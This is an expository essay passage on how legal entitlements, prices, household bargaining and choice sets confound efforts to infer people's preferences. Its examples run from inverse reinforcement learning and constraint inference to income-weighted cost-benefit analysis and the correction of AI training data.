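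They also prove that mistakes about the list do no harm on average if each mistake is as likely as its reverse and the person would have made the same choice from either list. A law that keeps people from what they want most breaks the second condition.

They advise erring towards a long list, which makes the worst cases less likely. That is sensible for the worker who takes C, because a longer list might have included having no wage. But a long list will also tend to include jobs the law bars people from. A learner can detect that its list is too short, because someone will eventually take a job that isn't on it. It can't detect that A is wrongly listed, because people stay out of A whether they hate the job or are barred from it.

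### Why more of the same data don't help

The records fit equally well whether A is worth 2 and closed or worth −1,000 and open. Both explanations predict that 73% of workers will take B and 27% will take C, so collecting more of these records wouldn't help tell them apart. In econometric terms, the data don't identify the value of A.

More observations would not solve this problem. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* found that many reward functions can fit one person's behaviour, and this remains true even if the learner knows what that person would do in every situation.

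The learner can infer even less if it doesn't know how well people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. A worker who always takes B over C may like B better and choose sensibly, may like C better and always choose what she likes least, or may not care and take B by reflex. All these combinations of reward function and planner predict her behaviour perfectly.

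Choosing the simplest explanation of a worker's behavior may not reveal what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the planner and the reward function. The program for a worker who always chooses what she likes least is only two minus signs longer than the program for a sensible worker. The program for a worker who acts by reflex needs little more than a list of what she does.

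An accurate program would also have to describe her biases. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for various goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. So a learner that prefers short programs will tend to favor the reflex explanation over the true one. This step is harder to defend than the point about the minus signs, because it rests on informal arguments about how complicated people are. The whole result also assumes a "reasonable" programming language, a term nobody has defined precisely.

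People can still work out what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann think we do this using shared assumptions that we didn't learn from observing behaviour. One such assumption is that workers usually take the better of the jobs open to them. Few people would dispute this, and it rules out the possibility that a worker always chooses the job she likes least.

It doesn't settle whether A was available, but that problem is easier. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Amin and Singh about people who always choose as well as they can. If a learner could watch such people in every possible environment, with the consequences of each action varying between them, it could work out their reward function except for its scale and zero point. No learner will see every possible environment, but the result suggests looking for workers under a different law rather than more workers under the same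 one.

### Inferring the prohibition

A learner might try to infer the law from observed behaviour. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) assumes that the learner is given the reward function and has to infer what is forbidden.

Suppose the learner knows that the jobs are worth 2, 1 and 0. If A were open, about 67 workers in 100 would take it, but nobody did. The exponential formula gives the probability of a choice as exp(r) for the chosen job divided by the sum of exp(r) over all the permitted jobs. That sum is about 11.1 if A is permitted and about 3.7 if it isn't, so excluding A makes each worker's actual choice three times as probable. The learner therefore infers that something keeps people out of A.

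Ruling out any option that nobody took improves the fit a little, so without a limit the method would treat everything people hadn't done as forbidden. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one prohibition at a time, starting with the one that improves the fit most, and stop when the next would improve it too little. This means the learner misses prohibitions on things few people want to do. In a simulated grid where travellers went from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, the method failed to find a real ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because hardly anyone would have moved that way even if it were allowed.

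The method also requires that nobody in the data broke the rule. If one worker had got into A illegally, the learner would have to infer that A was open. Nor does the method distinguish legal limits from physical ones. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car that never goes above 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates quickly because its engine is too weak. Both count as constraints, though only the speed limit would disappear if the law changed.

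The main difficulty is that the learner must be given a description of what people want before it starts, which is what we hoped to find out. In a test with 16 volunteers, Scobee and Sastry dealt with this by first learning the reward function from people walking across an empty floor. They then used it to interpret how people walked with an obstacle in the way. The method found an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three others. The equivalent for the workers would be records of choices made before the law closed A.

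Later researchers have mostly kept the assumption. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from Scobee and Sastry's formulation. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that methods in this field generally treat the reward as observable because different combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same behaviour. The methods look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version that penalises larger sets. Preferring fewer prohibitions is reasonable for a robot in a room with one obstacle, but it could mislead a learner about a society with thousands of overlapping property rights.

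A learner needs the known reward because a prohibition can always be rewritten as a very large penalty. If A is worth 2 to a worker but taking it carries a penalty of 1,000, her total is −998, and she behaves just like a worker who faces no penalty but values the job itself at −998. Her choices reveal only the total, so the learner needs some other source of information to separate her opinion of the job from the legal penalty.

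Real penalties are often smaller, and then people's behaviour can show more. If the fine for crossing the walker's field were £50, she might cross anyway to fetch help for an injured friend. That would show that she could get in and that her usual reason for staying out could be outweighed. It still wouldn't show whether that reason was the fine or the bog.

### When the rules differ

If the law lets workers take job A, the learner can infer the job's value directly from their choices. About 67 of the 100 workers now take A and 24 take B, so the learner correctly estimates the gap in value between A and B as ln(67/24), or about 1.

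This assumes that the workers want the same things as before, that they know about the change, and that wages and conditions haven't changed at the same time. The learner can partly check the first assumption. In the exponential model, opening A should not change the odds between B and C, and they are almost the same, at 73 to 27 before the change and 24 to 9 after it. If only 10 workers had stayed in B and 23 in C, the learner would know that an assumption or the model was wrong. The workers' tastes might have changed, or A might resemble B so closely that it drew most of its workers from B.

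If most workers take A as soon as it is legal, they probably wanted it all along, but if hardly any do, the learner still can't be sure that A is unwanted. Employers may refuse to hire them, neighbours may disapprove, or the workers may have adapted to the old law and stopped thinking about A. A few more years of data would help, because habits may take time to change after the law does.

A learner can also compare people who live under different rules at the same time. If workers on one side of a border are allowed to take A and workers on the other side are not, the first group's choices show what the second group would probably do if allowed. This assumes that the two groups have similar tastes, but people who badly want A may move to where they can have it, leaving too many workers who want A on the open side and too few on the closed side. The squatters of San Francisco Solano made a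 good comparison because they had chosen their plots without knowing which ones would get titles, but few legal boundaries are as close to random.

Both comparisons provide evidence only about the option that the law opened, not about options still closed to everyone. If no country lets people sell a kidney, there is no group of lawful sellers to compare with the rest.

### When nobody recorded the choice set

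Economists have ways to study choices without knowing which options each person considered. In *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (2021), Jason Abaluck and Abi Adams-Prassl look for choices that respond unevenly to prices.

Suppose workers hold job B and could move to job C. If they all regularly compare the two jobs, cutting the wage in B by £1 should move as many workers as raising the wage in C by £1, because both changes alter the wage gap equally. If the cut moves six workers and the rise moves only two, a natural explanation is that many workers look at other jobs only when their own gets worse. The size of the difference between these responses helps an economist estimate how many workers were looking, and so distinguish those who dislike C from those who had not considered it.

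The method assumes that a pound matters equally in either job, and that the economist has the right model of what makes people consider other jobs. It was designed for options that people overlook, and it works less well for those the law forbids. If A is closed to everyone, changing its wage will move nobody. If everyone hated A, changing its wage within any ordinary range would also move nobody. An uneven response can appear only if some people can choose the option.

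In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2021), Levon Barseghyan and colleagues assume much less, and they apply their method to car insurance. Their basic model requires the researcher to know only the smallest number of options each person could have had. It allows a person's options to depend on their preferences, as they would if people who wanted A had moved to places where A was available. Because the model assumes less, it gives a range of possible preferences instead of a single answer.

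Suppose we know only that each worker had at least two of the three jobs to choose from, and that nobody makes mistakes. A worker who took B can't rank it last. But she may have had only A and B to choose from, so we can't infer that she likes B better than C. The share of workers who rank A first could be anything from none to all. Prices and other information might narrow that range, but a wide range still describes the records better than a single value of −1,000. If the law left some workers with only one job to choose from, even the assumption of two options would be wrong.

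### A rule that people with different goals share

The walker's log would be more informative if it included other people. A jogger may avoid the field because it is boggy, but a botanist who studies bog plants or a child who likes cows would want to go in. If all of them keep out, a rule against entering becomes a better explanation than a shared dislike of the field.

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes a learner that infers norms from the options other agents pass up. It assumes that all agents follow the same norms while pursuing their own interests. When it sees agents repeatedly pass up something that would benefit them, it becomes more confident in a norm that would explain their restraint. Each agent's reward includes a penalty for breaking a norm, but the learner can separate that penalty from the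 agent's other wants because it has a good model of what those wants are.

The test used a simulated world where agents collect apples, which grow more slowly if the river gets dirty. One norm forbids taking apples from another agent's territory. Others include duties to clean the river and to pay the cleaner. The learner watched three experienced agents follow five norms and had to identify those five among 68 possible norms.

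A quarter of the way through the 300 steps, the learner had found 25% of the real norms on average, and 47% of the norms it had inferred were real. By the end, it had found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of those it had inferred were real. More observation therefore added both real and false norms. Some of the false norms were harmless because they overlapped with real ones. Others came from mistaking a side effect of the agents' behavior for a prohibition. The agents kept the river clean, so they never moved around when it was more than 55% dirty, and the learner inferred that moving was forbidden when the river was that dirty.

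The learner also made the opposite mistake with the norm that farmers must pay the cleaner. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed, so the learner ended up only 40% confident that the norm existed.

The method's main assumption, that everyone shares the norms, needs to be applied carefully to property. Because the owner of a field walks in it every day, a learner looking for a rule that nobody may enter the field will find none. It could find a rule against entering other people's land if it knew whose land was whose, and in the simulation the territories were visibly marked. A rule that applies to only one group is even harder to learn, because the learner can use only that group's behaviour as evidence.

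The learner's great advantage is that it can find unwritten rules. Suppose farmhands keep off the village common even when they want to pick berries, exercise their dogs or get to the shop quickly, while people from the leading families cross it. The learner could infer that farmhands aren't welcome there. It still couldn't tell whether they obeyed out of respect or out of fear for their jobs. And if farmhands stayed away because a bull on the common frightened only them, the learner might wrongly infer a norm.

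### Whether language models look past the surface

The methods above all require someone to specify a model of choice. Developers may hope that a large language model, trained on so much writing about people, would infer on its own what explains a pattern of choices. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with choices that two explanations fit equally well.

They give the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain her options, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant that understood what she valued would recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that had noticed only the doctors' specialty would recommend family doctors.

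In the benchmark, a model first reads about a user who repeatedly chooses between two AI assistants. The user always picks the one with a particular moral or social value, such as avoiding harm, and a particular surface feature, such as formal language. The rejected assistant might be committed to justice and use informal language. The model then has to predict the user's choice when the surface features are swapped, so that the assistant that avoids harm is informal and the one committed to justice is formal. Ashkinaze and colleagues built 400 combinations of values, features and settings, and asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and the Llama family 12,000 test questions each.

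On average, the models followed the value 30% of the time and the surface feature 70%. Guessing would have given 50% each. Every model scored below 50%, and larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. Reading 40 examples instead of 20 made no difference, which we should expect because every example fitted both explanations. Telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the average only to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

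The models did better with some values than others, following tradition 51% of the time and universalism, a concern for everyone's welfare, 42%. They could identify the right assistant when the researchers told them which value the user preferred, so their difficulty seems to be inferring the value from the choices.

This is useful evidence that a language model won't necessarily find the deeper explanation of a pattern of choices. It is weaker evidence about entitlements, because the users were imaginary and could always have picked either assistant. No option was missing because of a law or a lack of money. A model that followed the surface feature wasn't exactly wrong, since the examples gave it no reason to prefer one explanation to the other. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that a model shouldn't always predict the choice that fits the value, and they suggest that differences between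 models may be more informative than the raw scores. The newest of the nine models dates from April 2025, so later ones may behave differently. The models also learned about each user from a prompt, and they might learn something different from training on millions of choices.

The same design could test for entitlements directly. Researchers could show a model the records of workers who took B and C, tell it in half the cases that the law had barred them from A, and ask how many would take A if they could start again with all three jobs open. A model that accounted for choice sets would predict few takers if A had been open to the workers. If the law had barred them from A, it would answer that the records were not enough to tell.

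## Whether individual preferences can be recovered from prices and household spending

Even if everyone in a city were free to buy anything in its shops, the price of bread would still combine what thousands of people want with how much money each of them has. A household's grocery bill raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because it combines the wants of everyone who lives there. Economists have tried to infer individual preferences from both prices and household spending.

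### What a price adds together

In 1960 the economist Takashi Negishi showed that a competitive market can produce the same result as a planner who maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utility,

α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ,

where uᵢ is person i's utility and αᵢ is the weight on it. This holds under standard conditions: nobody can influence prices, one person's consumption doesn't affect another's, and extra goods add less and less utility. Each weight is 1/λᵢ, where λᵢ is the person's marginal utility of income, the extra utility she would get from one more pound.

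A shopper keeps buying a good until the extra utility from one more unit equals its price times λᵢ. The planner distributes the good so that each person's extra utility from one more unit, multiplied by αᵢ, is the same. If αᵢ is 1/λᵢ, that common value is the price, so shoppers and the planner arrive at the same distribution.

Suppose a baker has one cake left. An extra pound would give a poor customer 4 units of utility and a rich one 1 unit, while the cake would give the poor customer 3 units and the rich one 1. The poor customer will therefore pay up to 75p and the rich one up to £1, and the rich customer gets the cake. Negishi's planner agrees, because 3 × ¼ is less than 1 × 1. (In the economy of water and bread, if utility is logarithmic, the weights are simply Ana's and Ben's shares of the wealth.)

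The weights depend on the units of utility, so they don't prove that the market favours the rich. If we multiplied the poor customer's utility by ten, her weight would fall to a tenth and her purchases would stay the same. To conclude that the rich count for more, we also have to assume that an extra pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one. Most people would accept that assumption, but we can't infer it from prices.

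Some climate economists use Negishi's weights on purpose. William Nordhaus's RICE model divides the world into regions, and without the weights, the policy with the highest total utility would move a great deal of income from rich regions to poor ones. Elizabeth Stanton objected in 2011 that the weights build the existing distribution of income into what the model maximizes.

### Posner's growth hormone

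The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner argued from 1979 that the law should maximise wealth. He defined wealth as the total value of everything in society, measured by people's willingness to accept payment for what they own and their willingness to pay for what they don't. Coleman and Kraus (1986) explain in *Rethinking the Theory of Legal Rights* that a court following this approach leaves people to trade rights among themselves when bargaining is easy. When it isn't, the court imagines the bargain they would have struck and gives the right to whoever would have paid the most.

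Posner's textbook *Economic Analysis of Law* gives the example of a scarce, expensive growth hormone. A poor family's child will be a dwarf without it, but the family couldn't pay for it even by borrowing against his expected earnings as an adult. A rich family's child will reach a normal height anyway, but his parents would like him to be a few inches taller. Posner says that the hormone is more valuable to the rich family, although it would bring more happiness to the poor one. He uses "value" to mean willingness to pay, so he isn't claiming that the rich family wants the hormone more.

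The philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied in *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980) that a gain in wealth of this kind may not improve society at all. In his example, Derek is poor and ill, and a book is one of his few comforts. He would sell it for $2 because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and would pay $3 for it in case he ever feels like reading it. If an official takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya without compensation, society's wealth rises by $1, but Derek is much worse off and Amartya is barely better off. Dworkin argues that the extra dollar does nothing to offset Derek's loss.

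Posner answered that maximising wealth usually serves other things people care about, such as liberty and happiness, and that people might agree in advance to a legal system that maximised wealth. These arguments could justify a general policy, but Posner accepted that people who can't earn a living would have no say in how society uses its resources unless someone with wealth cared about them.

Zerbe, in *Justice and the Evolution of the Common Law*, tries to improve the method by counting that kind of concern. In his example, a city has to put a waste incinerator in either a rich neighbourhood or a poor one. The usual test favours the poor one, where land is cheaper and residents would pay less to keep the incinerator away. There, it brings society $100,000 in benefits, costs $60,000 and does $20,000 of harm to the neighbourhood, for a net gain of $20,000. But other citizens think it unfair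 to leave the residents uncompensated, and value avoiding this at $50,000. Counting their concern turns the gain into a loss of $30,000. Spending $21,000 to prevent the pollution would remove both kinds of harm and leave a gain of $19,000.

This is better for the neighbourhood, but its protection still depends on what outsiders would pay to see it treated fairly. If those outsiders had less money or less sympathy, the calculation would again favour the incinerator, even if the residents hated it just as much. Zerbe himself warns of a downward spiral in which each such decision leaves a poor neighbourhood less able to protect itself the next time.

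### What prices and ownership records can identify together

In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that if there are at least as many consumers as goods, almost any response of total demand to prices could come from people who each have consistent preferences. An observer therefore can't learn much about who wants what from prices alone.

An observer can learn more if he also knows what each person owned before trading. Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed in *Testable Restrictions on the Equilibrium Manifold* (1996) that this information can reveal that someone's choices were inconsistent, even if nobody recorded them. They test whether any set of unrecorded purchases could add up to the total supply and satisfy Afriat's inequalities for every person.

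A made-up village shows how this could fail. A family lives entirely on fish and bread.

| | Fish in the village | Loaves in the village | Price of a fish | Price of a loaf | Value of what the family owns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 3 | 10 | £1 | £2 | £10 |
| Second year | 10 | 3 | £2 | £1 | £10 |

There were only three fish in the first year, so the family can't have bought more than that. Any £10 basket it could have bought that year would therefore have cost at most £9.50 in the second. The same reasoning about loaves shows that whatever it bought in the second year would have cost at most £9.50 in the first. Each year the family could have bought the other year's basket and had money left over, so no stable ranking of fish and bread can explain its choices. An observer who didn't know the family's wealth couldn't draw this conclusion, because the family might have been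 rich in one year and poor in the other.

Recovering preferences is harder than finding a contradiction. In *Testable implications of general equilibrium theory* (2004), Pierre-André Chiappori, Ivar Ekeland, Felix Kübler and Heracles Polemarchakis asked what observers could learn about preferences if they knew how prices change whenever individual holdings change.

Suppose fish and bread cost the same, and a relative sends one family eight fish and two loaves. If prices don't change, everyone else has the same wealth as before and buys the same things. The family must therefore have ended up with the ten extra items, so we can infer that it would spend 80% of this extra wealth on fish. By repeating this at different prices and levels of wealth, an observer could learn how the family's purchases change as it gets richer, without directly observing what it consumes.

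The observer still wouldn't know what the family bought to begin with. If he could start from a family that owned nothing, he could add up all the changes to find out. Otherwise he has to use the theory of choice, which says that if a person ranks options consistently, their responses to changes in prices and in income must fit together. With three or more goods, this usually leaves only one possible set of preferences. The exception is when people spend each extra pound in the same way however rich they are, because their responses to income then give the observer too little information.

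These results resolve part of the worry about prices and entitlements. An unequal division of property undermines the evidence less if someone has recorded it, and changes in that division let an observer separate one person's preferences from another's.

The theorems establish that prices and ownership records could be enough to recover preferences, but no country keeps the records required. The observer would need to know what each person, or at least each type of person, owns, including working time and skills as well as land and savings. He would also need to see the market under many divisions of property while tastes stay the same. If Sunstein is right that ownership affects what people want, each change in holdings would alter the preferences it was supposed to reveal. People must also be free to trade whatever they like at the going price, since a hidden limit on someone's options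 would look like a lack of interest.

### Couples who share a budget

Surveys of household spending are more detailed than prices, but they usually record what a couple bought without showing which partner wanted it. Economists used to treat a couple as a single person with one set of preferences. On that assumption, which partner receives a sum of money shouldn't affect what the couple buys, because they will pool it.

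Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales used a British reform to test whether couples pool their income in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?* (1997). Between 1977 and 1979 the government replaced a tax allowance for children, which had mostly raised fathers' take-home pay, with a child benefit paid to mothers. By April 1979 mothers were receiving £4 a week for each child. The reform moved money from fathers to mothers and had less effect on a couple's total income.

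Lundberg and colleagues used the national Family Expenditure Survey to compare families' spending before and after the reform. They looked at clothing because it is usually clear whether a garment is for a man, a woman or a child. After the reform, families with children spent more on women's and children's clothes relative to men's, which shouldn't have happened if these families had pooled their money.

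Fashion or women's wages could also have changed around the same time. Julie Hotchkiss reported in 2005 that spending on women's clothing had also risen relative to men's among childless couples, who received no child benefit. Jennifer Ward-Batts later used individual household records and still rejected income pooling. The reform probably did affect what families bought, but the clothing figures alone don't show by how much.

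Chiappori had already proposed an alternative to treating a couple as one person. In his collective model, each partner has a ranking of his or her own, and they reach an efficient agreement, so that neither could do better without the other doing worse. They act as if they were maximising

μu_w + (1 − μ)u_h,

where u_w and u_h are the wife's and husband's utilities and μ measures her influence. This is Negishi's weighted sum for an economy of two people. A change in the law that strengthens her position can raise μ, and so change what the couple buys, even if both partners want exactly what they wanted before.

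When each partner cares only about his or her own consumption, the agreement works as if the couple divided its income and each partner spent a share as he or she liked. The model also allows partners to care about each other's overall happiness, but joint purchases such as heating and children's shoes complicate it.

### Divorce law as a source of evidence

Divorce law affects what each partner would have if they separated, and therefore what each can ask for while they stay together. Chiappori, Bernard Fortin and Guy Lacroix studied this in *Marriage Market, Divorce Legislation, and Household Labor Supply* (2002), using 1988 data on working couples in different American states. They scored each state on four features of its divorce law, including how courts divided property and how well the state enforced support payments. They also used the ratio of men to women, since a wife can ask for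 more where there are many other potential husbands.

"Marriage Market, Divorce Legislation, and Household Labor Supply" reports that wives worked fewer hours and husbands more in US states where divorce law favoured women, as the model predicts if such laws shift income towards wives. An increase of one percentage point in the proportion of men had a similar effect, equivalent to shifting a little over $2,000 a year to the wife. A researcher who ignored the law might have concluded that women in those states cared less about having a job.

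States compared in a single year may have different laws because their residents wanted different things. Alessandra Voena's *Yours, Mine, and Ours* (2015) handles this problem better by following changes in the law over time. Many American states began to allow unilateral divorce, in which one partner can end the marriage without the other's consent. Voena found that in states where the law also split property equally, the introduction of unilateral divorce was associated with higher household savings and fewer wives in paid work.

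Voena's explanation is that many wives had been getting less than half of what the couple consumed. Once a wife could leave with half the property, her husband had to offer her a better deal to persuade her to stay, and she took part of it by doing less paid work. This explanation relies on a full model of saving, work and divorce, so it depends on more assumptions than the estimates of the changes in saving and employment do.

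### What a couple's behaviour can't show

The hours that two partners work can reveal how their shares of income change when wages or the law changes, but not how large the shares are. Suppose a reform moves £40 a week from a husband to his wife, and she responds by working three hours less. Her share may have risen from £200 to £240, or from £260 to £300. An analyst who assumed the higher figures could fit her behaviour equally well by supposing that she always spends her first £60 on things she regards as necessities. Economists say the model identifies the division of income only up to a constant.

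Individual preferences can be recovered with extra assumptions. Browning, Chiappori and Lewbel (2013) use the spending of single people, assuming that a woman's tastes for the goods she consumes are the same whether or not she is married. They can then estimate how much she gets within marriage. The assumption is convenient but hard to check, particularly if women who expect to marry learn to want different things from women who don't.

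The model can also go wrong if couples don't reach efficient agreements. Christopher Udry (1996) studied farming households in Burkina Faso, where husbands and wives controlled separate plots. Wives' plots produced less than similar plots their husbands planted with the same crop in the same year, mainly because households put less labour and manure into them. Udry estimated that households lost about 6% of their output this way. One possible reason is that a wife who let her husband farm her land might have struggled to get it back. An analyst who assumed efficiency would have had to explain the lower inputs some other way, perhaps as a lack of interest in farming.

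Household data can show that couples don't act as one person, and that a legal change probably shifted resources towards one of them. They are much less informative about what each partner would buy if deciding alone. When a mother spends her child benefit on shoes for her son, we learn that she has some influence over the money and thinks the shoes worth buying, but not whether she cares about the child more than her husband does, or whether he used to buy the shoes when he had the money.

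### Weighting money by income

Officials who have to choose between policies can't wait for an economist to recover everyone's preferences. One rough correction is to scale each person's willingness to pay by income. Viscusi (2024), in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not...*, quotes the formula that US officials adopted in 2023:

weight = (income / median income)^(−1.4).

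An elasticity of 1.4 means that when a person's income is 1% higher, an extra dollar is worth about 1.4% less to them. If this figure is right, multiplying by the weight undoes the advantage that Negishi's weights give to the rich.

In this example, one person earns half the median income and would pay 40 for a new park, while another earns four times the median and would pay 100 to keep the land for a car park. The table shows how their valuations count under different elasticities, where an elasticity of 0 means no weighting.

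| Elasticity | The poorer person's 40 counts as | The richer person's 100 counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 80 | 25 |
| 1.3 | 98 | 16 |
| 1.4 | 106 | 14 |
| 1.5 | 113 | 12.5 |

The park wins at any elasticity above about 0.44, so an official wouldn't need the exact number here, though she would in closer cases. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* lists estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5. The highest comes from Groom and Maddison, who pooled several techniques. One infers the elasticity from income tax rates, assuming that governments set them to demand an equal sacrifice from everyone, so the correction for legally assigned wealth relies partly on tax law.

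The formula also gives everyone with the same income the same weight, as if a pound meant as much to a healthy tenant as to a disabled one on the same pay. It doesn't account for how income is divided within a household either. A wife who controls little of her rich husband's income gets the same low weight as he does, although the studies of divorce law suggest that partners often have unequal shares.

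Weighting bids by income is least reliable for large sums. Suppose Posner's poor family earns half the median and can raise only £5,000 for the growth hormone, while the rich family earns four times the median and would pay £100,000. The weighted bids are about £13,200 and £14,400, so the rich child still gets the hormone. The formula estimates what an ordinary extra pound is worth to someone on a given income, but the poor family bid only £5,000 because they had no more. A higher elasticity would reverse the result, but an official could not use any elasticity to work out what the family would have paid if they had been able to.

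Viscusi objects to the weights for other reasons. If each household owns a house worth one year's income and the median income is $75,000, the formula gives a $25,000 house a weighted value of $116,400 and a $1,000,000 house a weighted value of $27,000. The government might then spend $116,400 to protect the $25,000 house from a flood. Giving the owner $70,700 in cash instead would leave the owner and the taxpayer each $45,700 better off.

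This argument is strong if the owner would get the cash. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal regulation, argued in 2023 that compensation of this kind is unlikely to happen or even come close. Without compensation, the choice is between protecting the poor owner's house and doing nothing for him, and his small bid is a poor measure of what the house means to him.

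### What governments use in 2026

In November 2023, OMB added the 1.4 formula to Circular A-4, its guidance for regulations, and Circular A-94, its guidance for other federal programmes. Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025), in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, explain that agencies could choose whether to use the weights but also had to publish traditional estimates. According to Viscusi, OMB also exempted reductions in the risk of death, which make up the largest share of the benefits of federal regulation. All past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis had opposed the weights.

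The policy didn't last long. The new Circular A-4 applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to other final rules from 1 January 2025. That January, the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) directed OMB to withdraw it and bring back the 2003 version, which Febrizio and colleagues say OMB did in February. In April, Vought's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) restored the 1992 version of that circular. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argued for the weights again in November, but no new federal guidance seems to have followed. In 2026, US agencies therefore work under the 2003 and 1992 circulars, without the formula.

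Britain still uses weights. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the government's guide to judging spending proposals, allows analysts to multiply a group's gains and losses by

(national median income / group's median income)^1.3.

Analysts first adjust incomes for household size and make-up, and they must show weighted and unweighted results side by side. The housing ministry, MHCLG, considers the weights most relevant to policies that help people on low incomes more than people on high ones. The Treasury assumes an elasticity of 1.3 for the weights but 1.0 for discounting, although both numbers are meant to describe how the value of money falls as people get richer. Someone on half the median income would have a weight of about 2.5 with an elasticity of 1.3, and 2 with an elasticity of 1.0.

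Analysts apply weights only after valuing each cost and benefit, and the Treasury tells them to start from market prices. It warns that prices can be misleading when sellers have market power, third parties are harmed or buyers lack information, but it doesn't include unequal wealth among its examples. It also suggests valuing green space by comparing house prices near and far from it. If rich buyers outbid others for homes beside a park, this method will mostly measure what the park is worth to rich buyers. A weight based on current residents' incomes wouldn't show what the park was worth to the people they outbid.

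Even after choosing a weight, an analyst has to know who will end up with the benefit. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) reviews a method for using weights in transport projects and considers how benefits in one market pass into others. For example, a faster train might save low-paid tenants an hour a day, and their landlords might then raise the rent by almost as much as that time is worth to the tenants. An analyst who gave the saved time a tenant's weight would be applying it to a gain that had mostly gone to the landlords, because property law entitles them to the rent.

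## Whether training data can be corrected for entitlements

An official who weights benefits by income corrects a few totals, but a developer who trains an AI system on people's choices would have to correct millions of records, often knowing little about the people who made those choices. Suppose an online supermarket trains a shopping assistant on its customers' purchases. The assistant should learn what each customer likes, but the records also reflect what the shop offered her, what she could afford and which options the shop had preselected. The developer could record what each customer could have bought, give some customers more weight, remove the effect of defaults, and ask customers about anything their purchases don't show.

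### Recording which options were open

Suppose a supermarket delivers fresh fish in town but not to the surrounding villages. Of its 1,000 customers in town, 300 buy fish, while none of its 1,000 customers in the villages can. An assistant trained only on the purchases would learn that villagers don't eat fish, and might keep leaving it out of their recipes even after the supermarket started delivering it there.

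If the developer adds a list of what the shop could deliver to each address, the data will show that 30% of the people who could buy fish did so. The data still won't show how many of the villagers, who couldn't buy fish, want it. The share of all customers who want fish could therefore be anywhere from 15%, if no villagers do, to 65%, if they all do. To narrow that range, the developer has to assume that villagers are as likely to want fish as people in town, perhaps after matching customers who buy similar amounts of tinned fish.

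A shop can usually work out past stock, prices and delivery areas from its own logs. It is less likely to know that a customer was paying with a voucher that covers only milk and fruit, or that she had £6 left until Friday. Even a perfect record of law, stock and income would leave some choice set errors, because it wouldn't show which of the available products she noticed.

### Reweighting the customers

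A household that spends £300 a week leaves about ten times as many purchases in the records as one that spends £30. The developer can scale the records so that each household counts once. If he knows what kind of household each customer belongs to, he can also give extra weight to kinds that are rarer among the shop's customers than in the population. Weighting cannot represent people who have never used the shop, because they have no records.

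Distributional weights also don't change what a purchase is evidence of. When a poor household buys cheap bread, its choice partly reflects its income, however heavily the developer weights the purchase, and the weight doesn't show what kind of bread the household would like.

Pooling choices from people who differ in ways the learner can't observe creates a further problem. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a learner that gives each option a single score will in effect rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others overall.

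Suppose 60 of 100 customers prefer a peanut bar to an oat bar, and the oat bar to a drier oat bar. The other 40 are allergic to peanuts, so they rank the oat bar first, the drier one second and the peanut bar last. Each customer compares every pair once.

- The peanut bar wins 60 comparisons against each oat bar, or 120 in total.
- The oat bar wins 40 against the peanut bar and 100 against the drier bar, or 140.
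- The drier bar wins 40 against the peanut bar and none against the oat bar.

The learner therefore ranks the oat bar first, although most customers prefer the peanut bar. If the shop had never stocked the drier bar, the learner would have ranked the peanut bar first. Customers' tastes are the same in both cases. The shop has the right to choose its stock, and its decision to stock a product that nobody likes best determines which bar the learner ranks first.

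Reweighting can correct each group's share of the records. If only 10 of every 100 people in the records had the allergy, the peanut bar would win 180 comparisons and the oat bar 110. Weighting the allergic customers up to their true 40% would restore the totals of 120 and 140. But no weighting can produce one ranking that suits both groups. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that the learner estimate a range of scores for each option instead of a single score. If the peanut bar had a wide range, the assistant could infer that customers disagree about it and ask before recommending one. The width wouldn't show whether they disagree because of allergies, taste or money.

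### Removing the effect of defaults

The supermarket also sells a weekly delivery plan. New customers see a form with a box for joining, which the shop leaves empty for a random half of them and ticks for the rest. 40% of customers join when they have to opt in, and 80% when they have to opt out. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how much an analyst can learn from such figures even if each person saw only one version of the form.

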